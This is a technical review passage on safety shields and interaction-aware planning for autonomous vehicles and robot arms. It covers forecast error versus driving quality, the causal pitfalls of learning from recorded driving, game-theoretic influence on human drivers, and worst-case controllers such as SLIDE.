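Developers usually judge a forecasting model by its average displacement error, the mean distance between another car's forecast path and its recorded path. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a lower error leads to better driving. They trained forecasting models on nearly 60,000 scenes from a traffic simulator, then used eight of them to drive a car in the same simulator. They ran each model with a simple planner and a more sophisticated one, using 50 scenes for each pairing. The driving score combined safety, speed and comfort.

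A model's error on recorded scenes had no significant correlation with its driving score. With the sophisticated planner, less accurate models even seemed to result in better driving, although the researchers did not believe this result. The error measured while each model was driving the car did predict the driving score. Their explanation is that different forecasts make the ego car drive differently, which changes how the other cars drive, so each model encounters different traffic. In the terms used earlier, the forecaster is part of the ego agent's policy, and replacing it changes the distribution of the data.

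Tran and colleagues calculate that this effect accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch between forecast error and driving score with the simple planner, and 70.3% with the sophisticated one. These are shares of a change in a correlation coefficient, over only eight models. They can't be added to the shares for other causes, because letting a model forecast several possible paths for each car removed 70% of the mismatch for the simple planner, and 70% and 77% add up to more than 100%.

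Forecasts also have to be fast. When the simulator ran in real time, a constant-velocity formula that takes a millisecond to compute led to better driving than any of the neural networks. For a shield, low error on held-out recordings is very weak evidence that its forecasts will stay accurate once it starts blocking actions.

### Cars that always yield

During the cafeteria trials, a patron noticed that the robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path whenever somebody blocked it. The patron then moved around with it, always staying in front, which the team called the "robot dance". This is one anecdote, but the patron was responding to the robot's general behavior as well as its position, and a fixed transition function cannot represent that kind of reaction.

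Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, uses game theory to make a similar argument about cars. Pedestrians who step into the road are playing a game of chicken with drivers. Suppose that crossing now is worth $b$ to a pedestrian, that being hit would cost her $L$, and that she believes the car will fail to stop with probability $p$. She gains from crossing if

$$b > pL.$$

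If $b$ is 1 and $L$ is 100,000, she crosses only when $p$ is below 0.00001. With human drivers, who may be drunk or looking at a phone, $p$ is often too high. With a car that she knows will always stop if it can, $p$ is close to zero, and she crosses. (This inequality is a simplification, with invented numbers.)

According to a summary by UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, pedestrians will be able to "act with impunity" around automated cars, which could slow the cars in cities enough to hamper their adoption. In an earlier article, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined the centres of Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. He also sees a possible benefit in the shift in power, since it might encourage neighbourhoods designed for walking. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) model the encounter between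 a car and a pedestrian or another car as a sequence of moves. They describe their model as a starting point for more realistic ones with real data.

The preceding arguments are theoretical, but questionnaires and video recordings of people near automated vehicles also suggest that pedestrians may take advantage once they understand that a vehicle always yields. Neither is conclusive, because questionnaires record only what people expect to do, and video shows what they did but not why. To attribute that behavior to the car's policy, researchers also need to know how people behaved at the same crossing before they learned the policy, or with a car that drives differently.

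If pedestrians exploit a shielded car, it would mostly become too cautious and spend its time waiting. Exploitation could also create risk, because a shield that relies on distances from data on human drivers will brake too late if pedestrians step out later and closer than they did in front of those drivers.

Caution may also be dangerous because a car that brakes where a human wouldn't is more likely to be hit from behind. Counting such crashes doesn't show whether the shield caused them, because drivers also hit cars waiting at red lights. A useful study would compare crashes per mile for human-driven and automated cars on the same roads, and separate the cases in which the struck car braked unexpectedly. The usual simulator scores are little help here, since nuPlan's penalises only collisions that are the ego car's fault, which normally excludes being struck from behind.

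An operator that finds its cars too timid might make them more assertive. It could tell from shorter journeys that the cars had changed, but not whether other road users had adjusted. If those road users had learned to expect hesitation, they would be least prepared for the assertive cars in the first weeks, like the drivers at the junction who no longer expected anyone to go.

### Tests that expose a missing reaction

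The most direct test is to fit a model of the other drivers while the ego car follows one policy, then switch to another policy, for instance by turning the shield on, and check whether the model still predicts what drivers do. If it doesn't, the engineer adds the car's position and action to the model and tries again. If that fixes the forecasts, the drivers were reacting by a fixed rule, and one model is enough. If drivers still behave differently when the positions and actions are the same, they are responding to the policy, and she has to repeat the test whenever the policy changes. If the error keeps changing while the policy stays fixed, the drivers are still learning.

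It is better to compare two forecasts by how often drivers give way than by how often they crash. Crashes on real roads are far too rare to show a difference in a reasonable time, but drivers decide whether to give way at every busy junction.

Replayed traffic can't show how people would react to a planner, because it does the same thing under every policy. Reactive simulators can, but only if their drivers respond properly to a car that leaves the recorded path. ReactSim-Bench checks this by giving the ego car an unfamiliar path and counting the collisions for which the other cars are at fault. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) instead forces the ego car back onto its recorded path. If the simulated traffic becomes clearly more realistic, the ego car's own policy was probably making it less so. Even a simulator that passes both checks includes only the reactions that its designers built in or that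 appear in its data. If the data come from before anyone had met an automated car, the simulated drivers won't have learned to exploit one.

Road tests can also miss some reactions. Picking a car's driving style at random each morning, as in Bell and colleagues' thought experiment, detects reactions to what the car does that day, but not to its reputation. To measure reactions to reputation, a company would have to assign each town a policy at random and keep the cars there on that policy until local drivers got used to it. That would take months, and some towns would get the more dangerous policy.

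## Why does more data not close the gap?

Instead of running trials in whole towns, a company could use the recordings of ordinary driving that developers of automated vehicles already have. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) trained a forecasting model on 19 million recorded scenes, equal to 18 years of continuous driving. One might expect a model to learn how people react from that much data, without any special trials.

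More recordings reduce *estimation error*, the error from seeing too few cases. If drivers give way 92% of the time, an estimate from 100 drivers is typically off by about 3 percentage points, and one from 10,000 drivers by about 0.3. But recordings show how people responded to an ego agent that chose its actions in a particular way. If the shielded agent will choose differently, the engineer may be measuring the wrong quantity, and more data would only make her estimate of that quantity more precise.

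### Polite and hurried drivers

In an invented example, half of all drivers are polite and always yield when the ego car goes. The other half are hurried and yield 20% of the time. In the recordings, a human drives the ego car. She can usually tell the two kinds apart, perhaps from the other driver's face, and she goes in front of 90% of the polite drivers and 10% of the hurried ones. The recordings contain only positions and speeds.

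| Driver | Encounters | Ego car went | Yielded when it went | Would yield if it always went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 500 | 450 | 450 | 500 |
| Hurried | 500 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 460 (92%) | 600 (60%) |

The 92% is a *conditional* probability, which describes what drivers did in the cases where the ego car went. The 60% is an *interventional* probability, which describes what they would do if something made the car go regardless of who was coming. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a widely used theory of causality, writes the intervention as $do(\text{go})$. With $t$ for the driver's type,

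$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{go}) = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{go})\,P(\text{yield} \mid \text{go}, t) = 0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0.2 = 0.92,$$

$$P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{go})) = \sum_t P(t)\,P(\text{yield} \mid \text{go}, t) = 0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.2 = 0.60.$$

Suppose a shield blocks any action with more than a 10% chance of meeting a driver who doesn't yield. From recordings of a human driver, it calculates an 8% chance and lets the car go, but the true chance is 40% for a car that goes every time. Held-out recordings would not reveal the error, because drivers yield 92% of the time there too. That figure is correct for a car that chooses when to go as the human did, but not for one that can't read other drivers' faces.

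These drivers follow fixed rules that don't depend on the ego car's policy. Adding the car's position and action to the model corrects forecasts for such drivers only if the model includes everything relevant. Here the car's action also indicates the driver's type, but only while the car chooses its actions based on that type. Recording the type, or whatever reveals it, would solve the problem.

Without that, the recordings only narrow the answer to a range. In 460 of the 1,000 encounters, the car went and the driver yielded. In another 500, the car waited, and nobody knows what the driver would have done. The interventional probability could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 96%. The range is as wide as the share of encounters in which the car waited, so a million more recordings from the same human would not narrow it.

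Conditional and interventional probabilities agree when nothing unrecorded affects both the ego agent's choice and the other agents' response, and the data include the action in question. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that even a perfectly learned joint model of actions and outcomes determines only the conditional probabilities, and only for actions that the recorded policy sometimes took. Interpreting them causally takes extra assumptions.

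### Forecasts that know the ego car's plan

Tolstaya and colleagues' method, *conditional behaviour prediction*, gives a model the recent past of every car and the future path of one of them, the ego agent. During training, this is the path the car really took. After training, a planner can enter any candidate path and get a forecast of how the other cars would respond. Adding the ego agent's future path reduced the average forecast error by about 10%, but by only 0.8% on Argoverse, a public dataset.

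Tolstaya and colleagues describe a case where the method fails. Two cars in neighbouring lanes slow down for the same traffic light, and the forecast for one changes when the model receives the path of the other, as if one had caused the other to brake. They suggest first checking whether the planned path is likely in that scene. This would catch unusual plans, but it wouldn't help with the polite and hurried drivers, because the ego car goes in half of the recorded encounters and the check would therefore treat going as likely.

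Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, found a different flaw in conditional prediction. They simulated a human's car and a robot car heading for the same crossing point, each 15 metres away. The human's car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the human had priority. Both normally followed the Intelligent Driver Model with random noise. The robot planned to accelerate hard and go first.

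The conditional forecast predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the researchers forced the robot to follow the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and even when he did, he started braking much later than forecast. In normal driving, a robot speeds up like this mainly when the other car has already slowed, so its acceleration is evidence that the human yielded earlier. Using that evidence to forecast his behavior amounts to assuming that he knows the plan in advance.

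The researchers then looked for the same flaw in Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts paths, using nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. They divided the ego car's six-second future into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of other cars over the first two seconds. Real drivers can't respond to what hasn't happened yet, so the later parts should contribute nothing. They measured each part's contribution with the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding one input over every combination of the other inputs. They also tested a version of the network with the connection that fed the whole planned path into the start of the forecast blocked.

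| Part of the ego car's future | Contribution, original network | Contribution, blocked connection |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds 0–2 | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
| Seconds 2–4 | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
| Seconds 4–6 | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |

These values are for the error in the final forecast position. In the original network, each later part contributed about a third as much as the first two seconds. The standard deviations across scenes are several times the averages. Tang and colleagues point out that the bias would show up only in highly interactive situations, which are a small share of traffic, and that its consequences are hard to measure without driving.

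An ordinary benchmark could have favoured the flawed network. The flawed network improved a likelihood-based score by 13.4% over a version that didn't know the ego car's path, while the corrected network improved it by only 4.8%. The corrected network was marginally better at predicting final position.

Blocking the connection would not fix the forecast for polite and hurried drivers. The corrected network still receives the ego car's motion from the first two seconds, and in the recordings a car that moves forward during that time is usually facing a polite driver. The network could pass the test perfectly and still forecast 92%. Tang and colleagues call the test only a basic requirement.

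### What-if questions since 2025

Much of the recent work concerns *world models*, learned models that generate how a scene will develop after a given action. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for these models, arguing that giving a model an action as input does not establish how the world would respond to an action that nobody took.

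*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) tests a simple correction. The model forecasts the next moment with no action, the program overwrites the variables that the action sets, and the model continues the forecast from there. This represents the action correctly in environments where it affects other things only through the state it changes. It does not remove errors in the learned dynamics, such as predicting that an average driver will behave like a polite one.

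Explaining an incident afterwards also requires using evidence from the incident itself. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave two driving world models the start of a recorded episode and a different action for the ego car. The models' predictions did not match what would have happened, even in short episodes where the other cars didn't react, because the models didn't use what the rest of the recording showed. In our example, a driver who failed to yield must be hurried, and an investigator should use that fact. A shield has to decide before it has any such evidence.

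*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports that Trautman's warning about overaggressive robots also applies to planners that use ego-conditioned forecasts. On a set of hard scenes, *INTERACT* (2026) reports a gain of 2.28 points over the strongest earlier planner with learned reactions. It also finds that fixed forecasts can work well where reactions matter little, since they avoid the errors of a learned interaction model.

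### Two shields that learn their model

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keeps the risk within its limit for all probabilities in a set, which they compute from samples. For each action in each state, they count how often each outcome follows and calculate an interval that should contain its true probability. In their experiments, the overall confidence was 95%.

On Pac-Man, a media-streaming problem and a grid world, a shield that used the best single estimate of each probability frequently missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples, while this robust shield met it. With the smallest samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could satisfy the limit. The safety figures come from 15 episodes per evaluation and three random seeds, so they can't show small differences.

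The samples came from a simulator in which the researchers could try every action in every state. Trying an action is an intervention, so the estimate would approach 60% if the simulator contained polite and hurried drivers in the right proportions. Recordings of the human driver would give a very different result. If 92 of 100 drivers yielded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 96%, and if 9,200 of 10,000 yielded, it would run from about 91.5% to 92.5%. Neither interval contains 60%, because the confidence level accounts only for sampling error.

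If drivers respond to the ego agent's policy, even data from the simulator is not enough for the guarantee, because the proof assumes one fixed set of true probabilities. The intervals would have to contain the true probabilities under every policy the shield allows, and a learning agent may go through many such policies during training. Sampling actions one at a time doesn't correspond to any policy, so the programmer decides what the simulated drivers expect of the car.

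Rare events are also a problem, because no number of samples can prove that an unseen event is impossible. The method therefore needs either a list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for each of them. A new policy could make drivers do something they never did before, which would make the list or the minimum wrong. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave games with a second decision-maker to future work.

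The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts with a list of possible transitions but no probabilities, and by default the algorithm rebuilds it from the agent's own records every 1,000 episodes. This would help with the polite and hurried drivers. An agent that can't see the drivers' types goes in front of both kinds alike, so the rate in its own records would approach 60%. The data are free of the hidden influence as long as they record everything the agent bases its choices on.

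A cautious shield also blocks unfamiliar actions, so the agent could get stuck like the cars at the junction. To prevent this, the agent ignores the shield on 5% of steps and picks at random from all actions, and no guarantee covers those steps. Of the three estimation methods in the paper, only one gives a guarantee from a finite amount of data, and it isn't the default.

In an environment where the agent had to avoid falling into a gravity well, its final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and about 4% with the default adaptive shield. In the only environment with a moving opponent, an aircraft that changed altitude at random, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes with the default shield. The shield was meant to block actions with more than a 5% risk, but it often found no action within that limit and allowed the least risky ones instead. Rebuilding the shield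 every 250 episodes raised the unsafe share in the aircraft environment to 12.9%.

The algorithm adds each new observation to a running count and never discards old ones, which is reasonable only if the environment stays the same. Suppose that at the earlier junction, where the risk of going rose from 0.02 to 0.20, the shield already had records of 10,000 cars going and 200 crashes. A simple average would exceed the 0.05 limit only after another 2,000 cars had gone, about 400 of which would have crashed. With 100,000 old records, it would take another 20,000 cars and 4,000 crashes. A shield that used the upper end of an interval instead of the average would respond somewhat sooner. In practice, the company would see the crashes and stop the cars long before the shield corrected itself. Discarding old records would speed up the correction but make the estimates noisier, and drivers might then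 react to the corrected shield as well.

### Varying the ego agent's behaviour on purpose

The direct way to measure an interventional probability is to make the ego car go in randomly chosen encounters. A company would need about 370 such trials to estimate the 60% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The other driver would not yield in roughly 150 of them, compared with about 30 if the human driver had gone 370 times at moments she chose. Most of these conflicts need not become crashes, since the car can still brake, but they would involve people who never agreed to take part.

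A company with plenty of recordings lacks information only about the encounters in which the human driver waited, so it could run fewer trials. She would decide as usual, and the car would sometimes go when she had chosen to wait. About 78 trials would then give the same precision. But sensible drivers avoid going in these encounters because the other driver is usually hurried. In this case 90% of the other drivers are hurried, so 72% of the other drivers would not yield, and the trials would cause about 56 conflicts.

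Smaller actions are a safer way to test how others react. A car could edge forward and see whether the other driver slows, and her recorded response would give a clue to her type. Ma and colleagues also suggest natural experiments, in which the ego agent's behaviour varies for reasons unrelated to the people around it. For example, a software update might reach only half of a fleet, chosen by serial number. Like picking a driving style at random each morning, these experiments don't capture how people react to the car's reputation.

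Simulators can vary the action without endangering anyone. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) built a dataset in the CARLA driving simulator by returning to the same decision point and trying 12 alternatives to the expert's action, such as braking or steering left at three strengths. Each alternative lasted 2.5 seconds before the expert took over again. They kept 606 decision points with all 13 outcomes from 24,116 attempted drives. They reran each route from the start, so the traffic may not have been in exactly the same state each time, and they do not claim to have measured exact causal effects.

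The average error in forecasting the ego car's path was 2.20 metres for a model that received the scene and the action, and 4.24 metres for a model without the action. The first model also ranked the 13 options better. Khanzada and colleagues then added a safety check that allowed for the model's error in forecasting the distance to other road users. When they calibrated the check to be reliable, it rejected all the alternative actions.

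## Can a shield predict reactions and plan with them?

With a good enough forecast of other drivers' reactions, the ego agent can choose a path partly for its effect on them, as human drivers do when they edge into a full lane so that somebody lets them in. *Influence* is the change in other agents' behaviour that the ego agent's own choices cause. Researchers first built it into planners, which choose a vehicle's whole path, and later into shields.

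### Planning against a best response

Planners for autonomous cars traditionally forecast where the other cars will go and then stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead treated the other driver's path as a consequence of the ego car's path. Let $s$ be the present state, $u_e$ the ego car's path and $u_o$ the other driver's. Each driver has a reward function, $R_e$ or $R_o$, which scores a pair of paths. The ego car looks for

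$$u_e^* = \arg\max_{u_e} R_e\big(s,\,u_e,\,u_o^*(s,u_e)\big), \qquad u_o^*(s,u_e) = \arg\max_{u_o} R_o(s,\,u_e,\,u_o).$$

In the second equation, the other driver picks the path with the highest reward for her, given the ego car's path. Game theorists call this path her *best response*. The first equation is the ego car's problem, and it contains the second because the car has to predict her response to score each of its own possible paths.

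To use this, the car needs $R_o$. Sadigh and colleagues made it a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the lane boundaries and to other cars. They found the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from examples of driving to a reward function that would explain them. People don't drive perfectly, so the method assumes that

$$P(u_o \mid s, u_e) \propto e^{R_o(s,\,u_e,\,u_o)}.$$

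Better paths are exponentially more likely under this formula, but worse ones remain possible.

A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows how predicting a human driver's response changes the ego car's plan for entering a lane next to her. The car merges behind her if it treats her as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead, predicting that she will brake, if it takes her response into account. Without any hand-programmed manoeuvres, the same optimisation made the car block two lanes to push a driver into a third, and back up slightly at a four-way stop so that the other driver would go first.

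In the user study, people drove the other car while the ego car tried to make them slow down, speed up, change lanes or cross an intersection first. The results suggest that the ego car could bring about the changes it planned for, so a fairly simple model of a driver's rewards can be good enough to influence the driver. This does not show that the car is safe, since it may influence most drivers and still hit one who doesn't respond. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later review by Sadigh, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". User studies of a few manoeuvres are weak evidence that it is safer, because crashes are rare even among bad drivers.

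The car can also influence another driver to learn their driving style. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car starts with probabilities for the possible styles, such as attentive or distracted. Its reward includes a bonus for actions that reduce its uncertainty about the style, measured by entropy. Going from 50–50 to 90–10 reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.47, so an action likely to produce this change earns a bonus of about 0.53. At an intersection, the car inches forward to see whether it can go through. This clarified drivers' styles significantly better than watching passively.

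### Who goes first in a lane merge?

In the nested problem, the ego car moves first and the other driver adapts. A small example with invented rewards shows how much this order matters. The ego car can merge or wait, and a driver in the target lane can yield or hold her speed. Each cell gives the ego car's reward, then the driver's.

| | Driver yields | Driver holds her speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego car merges | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
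| Ego car waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the car merges, the driver's best response is to yield, because 1 is better than −10. If the car waits, her best response is to hold her speed. The car's best response is to merge if she yields and wait if she holds her speed.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's. This game has two, leaving aside one in which both sides choose at random. In one, the car merges and she yields, and in the other, the car waits and she holds her speed. The definition doesn't determine which one will occur. If the car plans for the first equilibrium while the driver expects the second, the car merges, she holds her speed, and both get −10.

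In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to a choice, taking into account that a follower will see it and give her best response. If the car leads, it merges, because merging makes the driver yield and earns the car 3, while waiting earns it 1. If the driver leads, she holds her speed, because that makes the car wait and earns her 3, while yielding earns her 1. The car's plan reverses when the designer picks a different leader, even though the rewards are the same. According to Sadigh's review, the group solved its game approximately as a leader–follower game, in which the car's actions shape the driver's.

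The plan also depends on how much weight the planner gives to the other driver's reward, which Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) set with a selfishness factor in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*. In the example above, suppose the car gives weight $w$ to its own reward and $1-w$ to hers. Merging is then worth $3w + (1-w) = 1 + 2w$, and waiting is worth $w + 3(1-w) = 3 - 2w$, so the car merges only if $w$ is above one half. Bansal and colleagues tested six settings with 21 people in a simulated task where two cars had to swap lanes. With some settings, both cars finished merging sooner, so one driver's gain isn't always the other's loss.

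### Planning over several seconds

In a real merge, the other driver keeps adjusting to what the car has done so far without knowing its planned path, whereas in the nested problem she knows that path in advance. Tang and colleagues found the same unrealistic foresight in conditional forecasts, where the other driver braked too early because the forecast already included the robot's acceleration.

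A *feedback* Stackelberg solution avoids this by solving the leader–follower game at every time step, working backward from the last. For each possible state, the computer tries every action of the ego car, finds the driver's best response to that action, and records the best result the car can get. It then moves back one step and repeats this with the recorded values, until it reaches the present. At each step, the driver responds only to the current state and the car's current action.

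The computation required grows very quickly with the number of variables, and describing two cars in ordinary detail takes eight. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) therefore splits the planning into two levels. The strategic level uses a simplified description of the cars and solves the feedback game over five seconds in half-second steps. One version used a grid of about 74,000 states, and a more detailed one used about 227,000. The tactical level uses realistic vehicle dynamics but plans only half a second ahead, in steps of 0.1 seconds, and uses the strategic game's values to account for what happens afterwards.

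On a simulated two-lane highway, the two levels together did better than a tactical planner alone. A planner that looks only half a second ahead misses most of a driver's response. For example, closing in on a slower driver may get her to change lanes after three or four seconds, but the planner's calculation includes only the penalty for getting close to her.

### What if the other driver does not yield?

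The main objection to these planners is that a car that counts on others to yield will crash when they don't. In the merge example, let $p$ be the probability that the driver yields if the car merges. Merging is worth $3p - 10(1-p) = 13p - 10$ on average, and waiting is worth 1, so merging pays only if

$$p > \tfrac{11}{13} \approx 0.85.$$

A planner that expects a best response sets $p$ to 1 and merges. Against the polite and hurried drivers from the earlier example, who would yield 60% of the time if the car always went, merging is worth −2.2 on average. A planner that used the 92% from the recordings would have valued it at about 2. A reward of −10 is also far too mild for a crash. With −1,000, the car should merge only if $p$ is above 0.998, so the planner would need to know $p$ to within a fraction of a percent.

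The formula for imperfect drivers does not give that number. With rewards of 1 for yielding and −10 for holding her speed, it predicts that a driver will hold her speed with probability $1/(1+e^{11})$, or about 1 in 60,000. But drivers who don't yield often haven't seen the car at all, so a model in which they see it and occasionally choose a collision by mistake will badly underestimate how many drivers don't yield.

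People also misjudge risks in systematic ways. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) compares the noisily rational model with a risk-aware model in which drivers can overestimate some probabilities and undervalue some rewards. In a traffic light test, participants chose a safer action than the rational one. Only the risk-aware model could explain this, because it learned that drivers overestimated the chance of the light turning red and undervalued running it. It was also the only one to predict the opposite behavior, when drivers accelerated to make the light. The two models did about equally well when people behaved rationally, so averaging over ordinary driving might hide the difference.

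Newer planners handle the uncertainty more explicitly. Börve's (2026) thesis on heavy trucks, *Towards Safe and Efficient, Interactive Planning with Learning-based Optimal Control*, notes that "interaction-aware" has come to describe systems whose forecasts include interactions between road users but do not change with the ego vehicle's plan. This report calls such forecasts exogenous. Börve's planners make the forecast depend on the plan. All three versions use model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the truck's path over a short future, rather than computing an equilibrium.

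The nominal version plans for the single most probable outcome. In the merge example, if drivers yield 60% of the time, it assumes they will yield, so it merges. The stochastic version uses the whole distribution, finds that merging is worth −2.2, and waits. The distributionally robust version plans for the worst distribution in a set. If the set covers yielding probabilities from 46% to 96%, which is all that recordings could establish about the polite and hurried drivers, it also waits. If the designer can narrow the set so that even its lowest value is above 85%, it merges. In simulation, Börve's vehicles used interaction to perform better and became cautious when they were uncertain. But simulated traffic follows its programmed rules, so these tests can't show whether a set learned from real drivers would contain the right value.

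### Worst-case shields

A designer who doesn't trust the planner can put a worst-case shield underneath it. Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin of the kind used in control barrier functions, which is negative in a crash. The shield assumes that the other agent will always do whatever is worst for the ego agent, and computes

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_{a}\ \min_{b \in B}\ V(s') \Big\},$$

where $a$ is the ego agent's action, $b$ is the other agent's action, $B$ contains everything the other agent could physically do, and $s'$ is the next state. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that the ego agent can guarantee from now on. If it isn't negative, the ego agent has a way to stay safe whatever the other agent does. The shield lets the planner act freely until the value is about to fall below zero, then takes over with the safest action.

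For example, a pedestrian stands two metres from a car's path and can run at up to 2 metres per second, so she could be in the path after one second. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If she starts running, the car must either pass her within that second or stop before it reaches her. At speed $v$ it covers $v$ metres in one second and needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop. If $v$ is above 10 metres per second, there is a stretch of road where it can do neither. At 15 metres per second, this stretch lies between 15 and 22.5 metres from her. The shield therefore slows the car to 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, for every pedestrian who stands that close. (This ignores the car's length and any delay before it brakes.)

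A shield that slows down for every pedestrian loses a lot of time in a city, and in a dense crowd it would make a robot freeze. Sudden braking can also cause rear-end collisions. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes one remedy, in which the planner predicts when its shield would step in and chooses a path that avoids triggering it.

However, a worst-case shield doesn't need a model of reactions, so its guarantee still holds if pedestrians learn to exploit the car. The designer only has to get the physical limits right, and these change much more slowly than people's habits, but they can still be wrong. If the pedestrian can run at 3 metres per second, she reaches the car's path after two thirds of a second, and the safe speed falls to about 6.7 metres per second.

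Forecasts can make such a shield less cautious by shrinking $B$. If the car could be sure that the pedestrian won't move faster than 1 metre per second, she would need two seconds to reach its path, and the safe speed would double to 20 metres per second. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) tests this idea at simulated intersections and roundabouts. A shield that guarded only against actions that were plausible under the forecast avoided collisions almost as well as a worst-case shield, and it pushed the car off its planned path less. The result holds when the forecast is perfect, so it doesn't show how dangerous a bad forecast is.

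### SLIDE: influence with a fallback

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, built a controller called SLIDE that influences people only while it still has a safe way out. In its task, a robot arm and a human arm reach for two mugs and two bottles on a table, and neither side knows what the other will pick. The robot can reach for a bottle first to persuade the person to take a mug. If she doesn't change her mind in time, the arms collide.

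The first component is a predictor like the one developed by Tolstaya and colleagues. It forecasts the person's next second of movement from the last second of both arms' motion and the robot's planned path for the next two seconds. It produces several possible movements, called modes, with a probability for each.

The second component turns this forecast into limits on the person's actions. It discards modes with very low probability, then finds the smallest and largest forces among the reasonably likely movements in each remaining mode. For example, suppose a joint could apply −10 to 10 units of force. If one mode gives a range of −2 to 3 and another gives 1 to 6, the combined limits are −2 to 6. This range replaces $B$ in the worst-case game. It changes with the robot's plan $u_e$, so we can write it as $B(u_e)$.

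The third component is the game itself:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max\big\{\, l(s),\ \max_{a}\ \min_{b \in B(u_e)}\ V(z') \big\}\Big\}.$$

(Pandya and colleagues write the same equation with all signs reversed.) The new term $l(s)$ is positive when the robot has reached an object, so a state is good only if the robot can finish the task without a collision. The state $z$ contains the arms' positions and movements and the robot's current belief, meaning the modes and their probabilities. The belief matters because the robot will keep updating its forecast as it observes the person. A reach that would be too risky if the robot could never learn more may be fine if the robot will know within half a second whether she is giving way, and can still pull back.

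The game has 39 dimensions, 15 of which describe the belief. That is far too many to solve the game exactly, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train neural networks against a simulated adversary that could choose any action within the limits. Training took about 61 hours, compared with 5 for a purely worst-case controller.

They then compared SLIDE with four other controllers in 1,000 random trials each. One used no safety method. The simple shield was the Safe Set Algorithm, which works much like a control barrier function. The worst-case controller solved the game with the full range of human actions. The last used a predictor that didn't know the robot's plan. The table's timeout share is 100% minus the shares of collisions and completed tasks.

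| Controller | Collisions | Completed | Timed out | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 3.5 s |
| Simple shield | 19.1% | 52.3% | 28.6% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case | 1.4% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 2.6 s |
| Predictor blind to the plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE's advantage over the worst-case controller is speed. It had 19 collisions in 1,000 trials to the worst-case controller's 14, a difference that could easily be chance. If the measured differences are real, SLIDE would save about 12 minutes over 1,000 reaches and cause five more collisions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard the arm hits. The simple shield's poor result is weak evidence about simple shields in general, because the researchers tuned it by hand and it sometimes exceeded the arm's force limits. They expect a better-tuned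 version to come close to the worst-case controller.

The worst-case controller still collided in 1.4% of the trials, probably because its neural network only approximates the exact solution. That solution would avoid collisions from every starting position where safety was possible.

SLIDE's speed comes from its narrower action limits. With the plan-aware predictor, the limits covered about 40% of the physically possible range on average, compared with 62% for the blind predictor. When the person was changing her goal, they covered about 64% and 69%, respectively. Knowing the plan therefore helped mostly when the person was not changing her goal, and gave the robot only slightly more freedom while it was influencing her.

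All the humans in these trials were simulated. The human in the training data always tried to take a different type of object from the robot's. This human estimated the robot's goal from its movements and switched targets if both seemed to be going for the same type. The researchers also tested SLIDE with two kinds of human that were not in its training data.

| Simulated human | Collisions | Completed | Average completion time |
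|---|---|---|---|
| Switches goals as in the training data | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
| Stubborn, never changes goal | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| Adversarial, heads for the robot's apparent goal | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

The stubborn human made almost no difference. In one trial, SLIDE first tried to get her to switch to another bottle, then picked a different object itself when she hadn't switched after a few steps. This worked because the limits covered every reasonably likely movement, not just the most likely one, so they already allowed for her carrying straight on.

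The adversarial human doubled the collision rate, an increase too large to be due to chance. She did the opposite of what the training data contained, so her actions sometimes fell outside the limits. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a robot could switch to the worst-case controller when its forecasts start to fail. It would have to switch early, because that controller can only help while a safe action still exists.

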